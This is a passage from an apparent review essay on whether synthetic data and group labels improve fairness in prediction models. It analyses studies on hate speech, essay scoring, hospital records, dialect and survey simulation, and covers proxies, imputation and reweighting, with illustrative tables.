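The evidence is mixed on whether naming the group in the prompt helps when a language model would otherwise produce the wrong default patient. In the Framingham experiment, the prompt that named the group did little or no better on AUROC than the generic one. In the most direct comparison on text, naming the group raised scores about as often as it lowered them. Naming the group can also lead a model to write stereotypes or to make the group too much like everyone else.

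Most studies change a prompt's wording and its examples together, so they can't show which one had the effect. This matters to developers because adding a group's name to a prompt is easy, while real examples from a small group are scarce.

### Hate speech about seven kinds of target

Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers to detect hateful posts and scored the classifiers separately on posts about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion, disability and age. A low score for religion means that the classifier is bad at recognising attacks on people for their religion, not that it works badly on posts by religious people.

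The researchers started with 1,000 real posts and aimed to add 30,000 synthetic ones, half of them hateful. They generated the posts with four small open models: OPT and OPT-IML, with 1.3 billion parameters each, and T5 and Flan-T5, with about 770 million each. All four are now dated and far weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers then ran a classifier trained on the real posts over the synthetic ones and discarded any post whose predicted label didn't match the intended one.

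They used each model in two ways. In few-shot prompting, they showed it three real posts and asked for a new one. In fine-tuning, they first trained it further on the 1,000 real posts. Each method had one version that named the target and one that didn't, giving eight comparisons. When a few-shot prompt named the target, its three examples were also about that target. In the versions that named targets, the researchers also requested equal numbers of posts about each of the seven, so the comparison mixes the effects of the label, the examples and a more even spread of topics.

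The table gives F1 scores on the hateful posts for two of the eight comparisons, along with two baselines.

| Target | Real posts only | OPT fine-tuned, target unnamed | OPT fine-tuned, target named | Flan-T5 few-shot, target unnamed | Flan-T5 few-shot, target named | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.634 | 0.653 | 0.637 | 0.651 | 0.687 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.707 | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.743 | 0.771 |
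| Origin | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.556 | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.582 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.778 | 0.806 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.601 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.690 | 0.777 | 0.724 | 0.744 | 0.799 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.590 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.589 |
| All hateful posts | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.662 | 0.684 | 0.714 |

Naming the target raised 13 of the 14 scores for individual targets in these two comparisons, but they are the most favourable of the eight. Over all eight, naming the target raised F1 for hateful posts in four and lowered it in four, and the average change was only 0.004. With few-shot OPT, for example, it lowered F1 for gender, origin, sexuality, religion and age but raised it for disability, from 0.776 to 0.791.

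Fine-tuned OPT seems to have gained so much because naming the target in the prompt fixed a generator that was otherwise writing nonsense, a fix that a stronger model wouldn't need. Two annotators read 70 posts from each set-up. They judged none of this model's posts realistic when the prompt named no target, and 66% realistic when it named one.

Flan-T5 generated realistic posts whether or not the prompt named a target, so its results are more informative, but they are uncertain. Its largest gain was 0.049, for origin, which is only about one standard error if the five runs are independent. Also, only 36% of the posts that the annotators read were about the target named in the prompt.

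Training on more realistic text did not reliably produce a better classifier. When the prompt named no target, none of the posts that few-shot T5 generated were realistic, yet the classifier trained on them reached an F1 of 0.700, as high as any classifier trained only on generated posts.

The last column of the table shows a method that takes much less computation. It makes edited copies of the real posts by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping or deleting words. It uses no information about the target, but it beat every generator for every target except age. The best equal mix of edited and generated posts did slightly better still, with an F1 of 0.722. In these mixtures, naming the target raised F1 in three of eight comparisons, and on average F1 fell by less than 0.003.

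Casula and Tonelli also tested the mixtures on HateCheck, a set of artificial sentences that mention groups such as women, Muslims or disabled people by name. Naming the target group in the prompt made more difference here, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the generator. With OPT and OPT-IML, it raised F1 for all seven HateCheck groups, with or without fine-tuning. For disabled people, F1 rose from 0.372 to 0.533 with fine-tuned OPT. With few-shot T5, naming the target lowered F1 for all seven groups.

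### Essays with right and wrong labels

A study from the testing organisation ETS comes closer to separating the effect of the label from the effect of the examples. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write extra training essays for an automated scorer. The real essays came from US students in grades 6 to 12, and human graders had scored them from 1 to 6.

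Each prompt contained five real essays with the same score, all by students from one racial or ethnic group. The prompt listed five possible groups but didn't say which one the students belonged to. The model had to name the group and then write new essays in the same style. The researchers sorted the results by whether the model had named the right group.

GPT-4 named the right group for 33% of essays (1,683 of 5,063), and GPT-4o for 34% (1,865 of 5,498). Random guessing among five equally common groups would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4 most often answered "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", regardless of which essays they received. The task is hard. A small classifier trained on thousands of the essays was right only 52.5% of the time, compared with about 44% for always answering "White".

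The researchers added the essays, except those based on White students' work, to 10,874 real ones. They then trained the scorer and tested it on 2,000 other real essays. The first table shows its agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and this version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

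| Students | Real essays only | GPT-4, right group | GPT-4, wrong group | GPT-4o, right group | GPT-4o, wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.805 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
| Black | 0.808 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.807 | 0.810 |
| Other | 0.808 | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| White | 0.836 | 0.838 | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| All | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.825 | 0.833 |

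The second table shows bias, which is the scorer's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means the scorer scored too high on average.

| Students | Real essays only | GPT-4, right group | GPT-4, wrong group | GPT-4o, right group | GPT-4o, wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Black | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
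| Hispanic | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Other | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With both generators, the essays with wrong labels gave slightly better overall agreement and less overall bias than those with right labels. This does not mean that wrong labels are useful, because the five example essays came from the true group in either case. A model that answered "Asian" when given Black students' essays still had Black students' writing to imitate. The sets with wrong labels were also more than twice as large (2,764 essays versus 1,249 for GPT-4, and 3,035 versus 1,182 for GPT-4o).

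The spread of scores may also have mattered. The researchers requested equal numbers of essays at each score from 1 to 6, whereas most real essays fell in the middle of the scale. Real essays by Black students averaged 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.95. GPT-4's essays based on Black students' work, but with the wrong label, averaged 3.8, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The scorer was therefore trained on many more very good and very bad essays, which could have improved it for reasons unrelated to race. Badola and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

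Comparing the groups also makes the drop in bias look less like a remedy for unequal treatment. The original scorer gave every group scores that were too high by a similar amount, and augmentation corrected this for White students as well, although no synthetic essay imitated their work. The difference between the most and least favoured groups was 0.03 before augmentation, 0.03 or 0.04 after augmentation with GPT-4, and 0.06 or 0.07 after augmentation with GPT-4o.

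Chance could explain many of the differences between columns. The test included only 98 essays by Asian students. If kappa behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation, a score of 0.81 on that many essays has a standard error of about 0.035, as large as most of the changes for that group. The researchers also used the 2,000 test essays to choose the best version of each scorer, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. Every prompt asked about race, so the study can't compare group-specific with group-unaware generation, but it suggests that the correct label adds little when the examples already come from the right group.

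### Group labels learned from hospital records

A group label can carry more information if the generator has learned its meaning from the developer's own data. FairPlay, the method Theodorou and colleagues used to balance hospital records, works this way. Its training data listed each patient's outcome and group before their diagnoses and laboratory results, so the generator learned which records tend to follow each combination of outcome and group.

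The rarest combinations could end up almost entirely synthetic, because the researchers added synthetic records to every combination until it was as large as the most common one. For example, if the most common combination was White patients who survived, with 80,000 records, and there were only 1,000 records of Black patients who died, they would generate 79,000 more records of Black patients who died.

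Besides MIMIC-IV, they used eICU, a database of intensive care stays across the United States. In one experiment they left out the group labels and balanced only the numbers of deaths and survivals. The F1 score for predicting deaths, averaged over five types of predictor, rose from 0.376 to 0.457 on eICU and from 0.296 to 0.329 on MIMIC-IV.

More than half of the rise on eICU came from one type of predictor, a random forest, whose F1 went from 0.272 to 0.487. Discarding records of survivors until the outcomes were balanced gave the random forest the same score. On MIMIC-IV, however, discarding records badly hurt performance, and the average F1 fell to 0.109. Generating records has a clear advantage on that dataset because the developer keeps all the real data.

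The researchers then added group labels, one attribute at a time. They report that overall performance improved by a similar amount, which suggests that most of that gain came from balancing the outcomes. The next table shows the F1 score of smaller groups divided by that of the largest group, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance.

| Attribute | Dataset | Real data | Copied records | FairPlay |
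|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | eICU | 0.772 | 0.898 | 1.038 |
| Gender | eICU | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| Race | MIMIC-IV | 1.217 | 1.165 | 1.197 |
| Insurance | MIMIC-IV | 0.907 | 0.946 | 0.923 |

FairPlay moved all four ratios closer to 1, but only the age ratio changed much. The race ratio barely moved. It started above 1 because the predictors had a lower F1 for White patients than for the other groups on average. Copying existing records narrowed the race and insurance gaps more than FairPlay did, but it also reduced overall performance on MIMIC-IV in the outcome-only experiment.

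Theodorou and colleagues suggest that balancing helps most where groups have clearly different medical records, as children and elderly people do. This fits the latent separation hypothesis of Alloula and colleagues, that a group's share of the data matters more when a model represents the group differently from others. But some groups in the eICU experiments, including children, were tiny, so their scores are very uncertain.

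The study doesn't show whether the group labels were necessary. It reports results by group for the runs with labels, but only overall results for the run without them. Balancing deaths and survivals without naming the groups might have helped each group just as much. The gains were in F1 rather than AUROC.

FairTabGen, the GPT-4o method of Nagesh and colleagues, does not settle the question either, because the researchers did not run the same prompt without race. The earlier prompting method from which they adapted their template had an overall AUROC of 0.639, almost the same as FairTabGen's 0.644, but these figures do not measure how well the predictors worked for Black patients.

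### Training on one group or on many

A developer who has synthetic examples about a group could train a predictor for that group on those examples alone. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PersonaHate*, using a synthetic hate speech detection dataset that covers 34 target groups. They chose 12 groups on which a small language model performed poorly, then trained the model on either about 2,000 examples about one group or about 67,000 examples about all 34.

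Training on all the groups gave a higher F1 than training on the target group alone for each of the 12 groups. The average was 79.9% compared with 55.6%. For posts about Christians, F1 was 86.5% compared with 37.7%, and for posts about Asian people, it was 67.1% compared with 62.5%. As in the census experiment with separate generators, restricting the data to one group may discard patterns that several groups share.

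The full dataset was also more than 30 times as large, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues held the size fixed and used a different classifier and four test sets. With 2,000 examples, covering 34 groups instead of one raised the average F1 only from 68.9% to 69.3%. With 10,000 examples, all written by a single language model, covering 34 groups instead of five raised it from 69.1% to 75.8%. Variety seems to help, but mainly once the dataset is large enough to include a reasonable number of examples from each group.

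### Stereotyped speech

Naming a group can change a model's output without making it more accurate. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models misrepresented the groups and made their members too similar to each other, which the researchers call flattening. They also warn that identity prompts can essentialize a group by treating membership as if it determined what a person is like.

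Synthetic records with this fault would mislead even if their averages were right. Suppose half the women in a group report chest pain during a heart attack and half do not. If a generator gives all of them mild chest pain, the average may look plausible, but a predictor can't learn to recognise either kind of patient.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, studied the language that models use when a prompt names the group. African American Vernacular English is another name for all or much of what other researchers call African American Language. The researchers told Gemma 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini to speak as an African American man or woman from a particular city who is being interviewed about their life. Each model produced 1,000 interviews, which the researchers compared with transcripts of 272 real ones.

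The table shows how often two grammatical features occur per 10,000 sentences. Negative concord means using more than one negative word to express a single negation, as in "I don't never have no problems".

| Feature | Real speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| "Ain't" | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |

GPT-4o-mini almost never used "ain't" or negative concord. Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as real speakers but negative concord only about a third as often as they did. Its output had a recognisable marker of the dialect without the right grammar, so a predictor trained on such text would learn from a version of the dialect that few patients speak.

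The content was also repetitive. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model and often found absent fathers, poverty and neighbourhood violence, sometimes with basketball or the army as a way out. They read informally and did not count how often these themes appear in the real interviews, so it is unclear how far the models exaggerated them. Despite these themes, the generated interviews were more cheerful on average than the real ones, especially those from GPT-4o-mini.

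Results were better for short posts. When the researchers asked for tweets in African American Vernacular English, Llama and GPT-4o-mini used negative concord about as often as real users, or slightly less, and the topics were mostly unproblematic. All three models tested date from 2024 and two are small, so newer models may do better. Before training on generated text, a developer can compare it with real text from the group.

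### Flattened differences between groups

The most detailed evidence on what a group label contributes comes from surveys. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) asked language models to predict how real people had answered survey questions. They used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions about economic inequality from one US survey by the Pew Research Center. Each prompt contained eight of the person's other answers, and some also contained a profile with 15 details, such as age, race, religion and income.

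The researchers found 1,281 differences between groups in the real answers, each of at least five percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance. A model reproduced a difference if its predictions showed one in the same direction that met the same conditions. The table shows the median over the eleven main models, except in the third row, which covers seven.

| Information in the prompt | Real differences reproduced |
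|---|---|
| Eight earlier answers | 22.6% |
| Eight earlier answers and the person's profile | 41.8% |
| The person's profile only | 40% |
| Eight earlier answers and a random other person's profile | 11.6% |

A correct profile therefore added a good deal of information about groups. The models reproduced nearly twice as many group differences with it as without it, and they did almost as well with the profile alone. But they still missed most of the differences, and the median predicted difference was about a fifth of its real size. About one in nine of the differences the models produced were in the wrong direction.

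For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to other respondents' answers to the same questions and gave it the same information about each person. It reproduced 82% of the differences, far more than the language model did when its prompt named the group. However, a developer who already had enough real answers to fit the regression would have less need for synthetic ones.

Wang, Shan and Ku use "flattening" to mean that different groups become too alike, whereas the earlier study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson uses it to mean that the members of one group become too alike. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think that the government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority. With race in the prompt, seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other.

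The models reproduced 76% of differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in their attitudes, such as opinions about government responsibilities. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. The models did worst on religion. The median difference they predicted in attitudes between religious groups was zero, and on one question about retirement income, seven models reversed a real difference of 34 points between Catholics and atheists.

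The researchers also tested whether the predictions depended on the person or on the label, by giving each respondent someone else's profile. The predictions then depended almost entirely on the label rather than on the evidence in the person's own answers. In reality, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own certain investments than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. With the swapped profiles, the predicted gap was 51 points between people labelled with those incomes and two points between people who actually had them.

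This could also happen with synthetic patients. If a prompt includes a patient's laboratory results and identifies the patient as Black, the generated diagnosis might reflect descriptions of Black patients in the training text more than the results. The researchers did not test this or train predictors on the models' answers. Larger models also did better. In five families of open models, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences than the smaller one, and the best models of any kind reproduced about 60%.

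### When a label is worth more than examples

Naming a group in the prompt can only elicit what the generator has already learned about that group. It should therefore help most where the training text describes the group accurately and membership itself is informative, as with income and investments. Age and sex may be similar in medicine, because textbooks describe at length the differences they make in many diseases. A label should help less with dialect or attitudes, which vary within a group and which people outside it often describe badly.

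FairPlay's generator learned its labels from the hospital's own patients, so each label selects a pattern from real data, whereas a developer who names a group in an ordinary prompt has to rely on whatever the training text contains. Some image generators that take a diagnosis and a demographic group as inputs learned their labels the same way FairPlay did, and Kulynych and colleagues cite evidence that adding the images these generators produce can make classifiers more consistent across groups.

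The earlier blood pressure example shows how accurate a label has to be. Group B's true average was 126, and the developer added 1,000 synthetic readings, which averaged 130, to the 100 real ones. Suppose naming the group moves the synthetic average part of the way towards 126.

| Synthetic readings added | Synthetic average | Typical error of the combined estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 |
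| Group not named | 130.0 | 3.7 |
| Label removes a fifth of the error | 129.2 | 3.0 |
| Label removes half of the error | 128.0 | 1.9 |
| Label removes three-quarters of the error | 127.0 | 1.1 |

If the label removes a fifth of the error, naming the group is better than not naming it, but using no synthetic data is better still. A developer who compares only the two prompts would see an improvement and could miss that both are worse than using no synthetic data. The label has to remove nearly half of the error before the synthetic readings are worth adding. The models in the survey study reproduced roughly a fifth of a real difference, though blood pressure may not behave like survey answers.

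Real examples don't depend on the training text, but a small number of them can be unrepresentative. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 20 randomly chosen readings is typically off by about 4.5 points, a larger error than that of the model's default of 130. Drawing new examples for each prompt from all 100 readings reduces the typical error to 2.0 points, but then the synthetic average is no more accurate than the average of the real readings.

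Whether the label or real readings give a better estimate of the group's average depends on how many readings the developer has. A label that gives an average of 129.2 is off by 3.2 points, about the same as the typical error from 39 real readings, so it is the better guide only if the developer has fewer than that. If the label gave an average of 127, the developer would need 400 real readings to match it. Few developers could know beforehand how accurate their label is, because they would need the group's true average to tell.

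## Ignoring group membership at other stages of building a model

Smolyak and colleagues see their Framingham results as part of a wider pattern. They write that studies in many other contexts have found unfair performance differences when developers ignore group membership throughout model building. They cite two 2021 reviews, *Ethical machine learning in healthcare* by Chen, Pierson and colleagues, and *A survey on bias and fairness in machine learning* by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues.

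Procedures that ignore group membership often work worse for some groups. There is much less evidence that ignoring membership is the cause, or that using group labels would help. In several experiments, including those by Smolyak and colleagues, using the labels either didn't improve predictions for the smaller group or made them worse.

### Leaving the group out of a model's inputs

Fairness through unawareness is the oldest and simplest way to ignore a group. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) formally defines a predictor f as satisfying this policy if the protected attribute Z is not among its inputs X. The definition restricts only the inputs, so a predictor could satisfy it while being right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in another.

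Ignoring group membership stops a model from using the label directly. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of removing gender and ethnicity from job applicants' résumés, which reduces explicit bias but leaves other features that carry the same information.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) made a version of this objection that researchers still cite. They call the policy "fairness through blindness" and the hidden information a "redundant encoding". In their example, deleting from a man's Facebook profile his sex and the sex he is interested in almost certainly does not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had found a way to predict this from the sexual preferences of his male friends. A redundant encoding can affect decisions even if the developer does not know it exists.

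A proxy is a feature or set of features that stands in for group membership. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, such as a ZIP code or surname, from complex ones, which reveal the group only through a combination of features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example of such a combination. Complex proxies are harder to find because each feature may look harmless on its own.

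A proxy can preserve much of the difference between groups, as an invented example shows. A bank has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B would fail to repay. The north of the city has 90% of the Group B applicants and 10% of the Group A applicants, and the south has the rest. Within each group, district makes no difference to repayment. The bank would then find that 19% of northern applicants and 11% of southern ones fail to repay.

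| Information the bank uses | Average predicted risk, Group A | Average predicted risk, Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| District only | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.4 points |
| Neither | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0 |

Replacing the group label with the district removes only about a third of the difference. It also creates new errors. A member of Group A in the north has a predicted risk of 19% instead of 10%, and a member of Group B in the south has 11% instead of 20%.

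The bank could also delete the district, but real proxies usually carry other information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses a similar bank, whose model learns that people from one postal code often default. It cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who argue that criteria legitimately relevant to a decision often happen to reveal group membership. If the north had just lost its main employer, district would help predict repayment for both groups, and deleting it would make the predictions worse for both.

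Some developers use group membership to train a predictor that does not need it afterwards. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* calls such methods "disparate learning processes". In the loan example, such a predictor could bring the two groups closer only by treating the districts differently. Lowering the predicted risk for the north would help the 100 members of Group A who live there but not the 100 members of Group B who live in the south.

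### Why proxies can reduce a performance gap

The proxy objection explains why a model without group labels may still make decisions that reject one group more often. Unequal performance between groups is a different problem, which proxies can help reduce.

Training that minimizes average error tends to favour the larger group's pattern. But if the other features reveal group membership, a flexible model can learn a separate pattern for each group without being given the label. These proxies stop unawareness from preventing discrimination, but they can also limit how much it reduces accuracy. If nothing else in the data reveals the group, a model trained without the label has to use one pattern for everyone.

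Smolyak and colleagues trained a random forest to predict people's race from their other features, and it separated the groups better in Framingham than in MIMIC-IV. In Framingham, it gave most White participants a low probability of being Hispanic, while the probabilities for Hispanic participants were spread evenly from 0 to 1. In MIMIC-IV, the probabilities for Black and White patients overlapped heavily. A flexible predictor without a race label could therefore recover more of the group differences in Framingham than in MIMIC-IV. The logistic regression they used could not do this in either dataset without added terms that let one feature change another's weight.

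Dwork and colleagues' own remedy is not to give the model a group label. The "awareness" in their title refers to knowing which people are similar for the task at hand. They require that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between two people, M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. Somebody has to supply the distances, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that this is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. Comparing people from different groups may take human judgment, because the same test score or income can mean different things in each.

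They also describe a way to misuse group membership. Suppose a lender has to accept equal shares of two groups. It could keep the acceptance rates equal but choose members of the smaller group at random instead of those most likely to repay. Many would default, and the lender could later cite those defaults to justify refusing the whole group.

Deleting group labels from the whole dataset, not only from the model's inputs, also prevents the developer from comparing groups directly. The developer can instead guess each person's group from the other features, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair with respect to the best such guess and still be unfair to the real groups.

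For example, suppose there are four equally common types of applicant, and 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of them, respectively, belong to Group B. If each type is assigned to its more likely group, the first two are labeled Group B and the last two Group A. A model that flags everyone in the first and third types appears to flag half of each group, but it actually flags 65% of Group B and 35% of Group A.

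### Filling in missing values

Before training a model, developers can delete records with missing values or fill in each missing value with an estimate, which is called imputation. Which values are missing often differs between groups. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) gives the example of low-income patients, who are more likely to refuse expensive tests. If the estimates are less accurate for one group, a model trained on them can inherit the errors.

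Filling in a group's missing values from its own data can be better than using data from all groups, but this depends on why the values are missing. Suppose a hospital has test results for all 900 patients in Group A, with an average of 100, but for only 20 of the 100 patients in Group B. The table compares two ways of filling in Group B's 80 missing results, using either the average of all available results or the average of Group B's available results.

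| Which members of Group B were tested | True average of the other 80 | Estimate from everyone's results | Estimate from Group B's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| The 20 who looked most ill | 105 | 101 | 130 |

If doctors chose the 20 patients they tested at random, the group-specific estimate is right, apart from chance, and the estimate that ignores the group is off by 20 points. If they tested only the patients who looked most ill, the group-specific estimate is off by 25 points and the one that ignores the group is off by only four. The hospital can't tell from the results it has how doctors chose the patients.

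*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) uses proofs and simulations to show that group-specific imputation can harm the group it is meant to help. In experiments on hospital records from MIMIC-III, the gap in missed cases between Black patients and others changed direction depending on the imputation method. A developer who chose the method by overall performance alone could therefore end up with a gap in either direction without noticing.

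### Imputation errors and prediction errors

The first systematic measurements of how imputation errors differ between groups came from Zhang and Long (2021), in *Fairness in Missing Data Imputation*. They took three datasets, removed values they knew, filled the gaps with seven standard methods, and compared the results with the truth. Within each group, they averaged the squared difference between the estimated and true values. They then subtracted the minority group's average from the majority group's:

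difference = error in majority group − error in minority group

A negative number means that the method estimates the minority group's missing values less accurately.

On COMPAS, the dataset of US criminal defendants, almost every method was less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones under almost every pattern of missing values. Almost all were more accurate for women than for men, although Zhang and Long treat women as the minority group, so small groups do not always get the worse estimates.

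They also trained a random forest on the completed records to predict reoffending. The table gives results for five of the seven methods when each value in half of the ten features had a 50% chance of being missing. The last column is the difference in false positive rates between Black and White defendants plus the difference in their false negative rates.

| Imputation method | Extra imputation error for Black defendants | Accuracy of predictor | Racial difference in error rates |
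|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (complete data) | – | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| missForest | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| MisGAN | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| MICE | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| SoftImpute | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| GAIN | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Most of the difference in imputation error that Zhang and Long call severely unfair seems to arise because Black defendants' missing values are harder to guess, so using the group label would not remove it. The variance of the missing values was 0.54 higher among Black defendants. Filling in each one with the average for the defendant's own group would therefore produce an extra error of 0.54 for Black defendants, about the same as missForest or MICE.

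The extra imputation error also had little effect on the predictor. With missForest, MisGAN and MICE, the racial difference in error rates was nearly the same as with complete data. SoftImpute and GAIN almost eliminated it, but the predictor became much less accurate. Zhang and Long interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The trade-off is unattractive, since a predictor could also treat the groups alike by labelling every defendant a future reoffender. Under one pattern of missing values, four of the methods produced a racial difference of 0.06 or less, but only 46% of the predictions were correct.

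The effect of group size is harder to judge from their data. In a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, imputation was almost always less accurate for patients who were not White, and Zhang and Long suggest that this is because there were so few of them. But with at most 25 such patients out of 649, a few unusual people could have produced the result.

In *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) object that Zhang and Long never define "severe", and that accurate imputation does not necessarily make predictions fair if the original data reflect past bias.

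Their own experiments used COMPAS, a German credit dataset of 1,000 people and US census records of 45,222 people. They removed values in three ways: at random, more often for the disadvantaged group, or depending on the value itself. They then deleted the incomplete records or filled the gaps with the most common value, a regression estimate, or values from similar people. They trained four types of classifier without the group label and compared groups on the share of people who got the favourable prediction, and on true and false positive rates.

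Deleting incomplete records produced the smallest differences between groups on average, even though it removes more records from the group with more missing values. The largest differences came from filling in the most common value, which ignores the group, and from copying values from similar people, which used the group label to decide who was similar. Whether a method used the label did not reliably predict how fair the results were.

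The choice of classifier mattered more often than the treatment of missing values. Bhatti and colleagues ran 18 fairness tests, three for each of six combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

| Choice or condition | Tests in which it had a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Type of classifier | 16 of 18 |
| Method of handling missing values | 13 of 18 |
| Reason the values were missing | 4 of 18 |

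They conclude that the reason for missing values does not significantly affect fairness, which fits most of these tests but not all. Random forests had the smallest differences between groups on average, and logistic regression had the largest. Random forests were also among the most accurate, so fairer models were not generally less accurate. The tests compare repeated splits of the same three datasets, which probably makes the effects look more certain than they are.

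### Using the group when fitting the predictor

Besides generating records, Smolyak and colleagues tested three standard remedies that use group membership, which they discuss only briefly: upweighting the minority group, training a separate model for it, and adding records with SMOTE. The next table shows how often each remedy gave the minority group a higher AUROC than the ordinary model.

| Remedy | MIMIC-IV | Framingham |
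|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | 0 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Separate model | 1 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| SMOTE | 0 of 9 | 1 of 8 |

In 43 of 51 comparisons, a remedy designed to help the minority group lowered AUROC for that group. The MIMIC-IV results are more reliable because thousands of patients remained for testing. For predicting which Black patients would return to the emergency department within three days, AUROC fell from 0.625 to 0.593 with upweighting and to 0.587 with SMOTE.

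The generic GPT-4 Turbo records, generated with a prompt that did not account for race, outperformed all three remedies in every one of the nine MIMIC-IV comparisons. If ignoring the group were the main cause of poor performance, the remedies should have outperformed the generic records.

The remedies probably failed because they made the model depend too heavily on 100 people. Suppose upweighting counts each of the 100 minority records ten times, so that together they carry as much weight as the 1,000 White records. A standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 2,000² / 11,000, or about 364. For estimating anything the groups have in common, the 1,100 records are then only about as informative as 364 equally weighted ones. Training a separate model for the minority group discards the White records completely.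 This lowered AUROC for CHF among Hispanic participants from 0.814 to 0.666.

The GPT-4 Turbo records lowered scores for Black participants in Framingham, so Smolyak and colleagues recommend using one of the standard remedies for them, such as upweighting for CVD. The table shows why this advice is hard to apply more widely.

| Outcome for Black participants | Ordinary model | Upweighting | Separate model | SMOTE |
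|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHD | 0.6028 | 0.5437 | 0.5928 | 0.5959 |
| CVD | 0.6796 | 0.7003 | 0.6075 | 0.6883 |
| CHF | 0.6531 | 0.6211 | 0.6783 | 0.6488 |

Upweighting raised AUROC for CVD by 0.021 but lowered it for CHD by 0.059. On CHD, all three remedies did worse than the ordinary model. Each test included at most 70 Black participants, so the best remedy for each outcome may have come out ahead by chance.

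The ordinary model in these comparisons already had a group indicator, so the comparisons do not show that a predictor should ignore the group. Smolyak and colleagues did not test a model without the indicator, so their experiments don't show whether leaving it out causes harm. They also did not test the compromise between shared and separate weights that Bi and colleagues describe. That compromise might avoid the instability of upweighting and separate models.

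### Race as an input to a clinical predictor

Whether a medical predictor should use race depends largely on why the groups differ in the data. The case for using it is strongest when risk factors actually affect the groups differently. Smolyak and colleagues cite earlier research in which the association between diabetes and cardiovascular events was twice as strong for Hispanic adults as for White adults. Adding a race indicator to a logistic regression doesn't capture this difference unless the developer also lets the weight on diabetes vary by race.

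The case against ignoring group membership is strongest when the records reflect unequal care. A predictor learns from recorded diagnoses, and a patient whose disease doctors failed to diagnose appears healthy in those records. Suppose two groups are the same size and do not differ in any other feature.

| | True disease rate | Recorded rate | Predicted with race | Predicted without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
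| **Real difference** | | | | |
| Group A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| **Doctors miss half of Group B's cases** | | | | |
| Group A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Group B | 20% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

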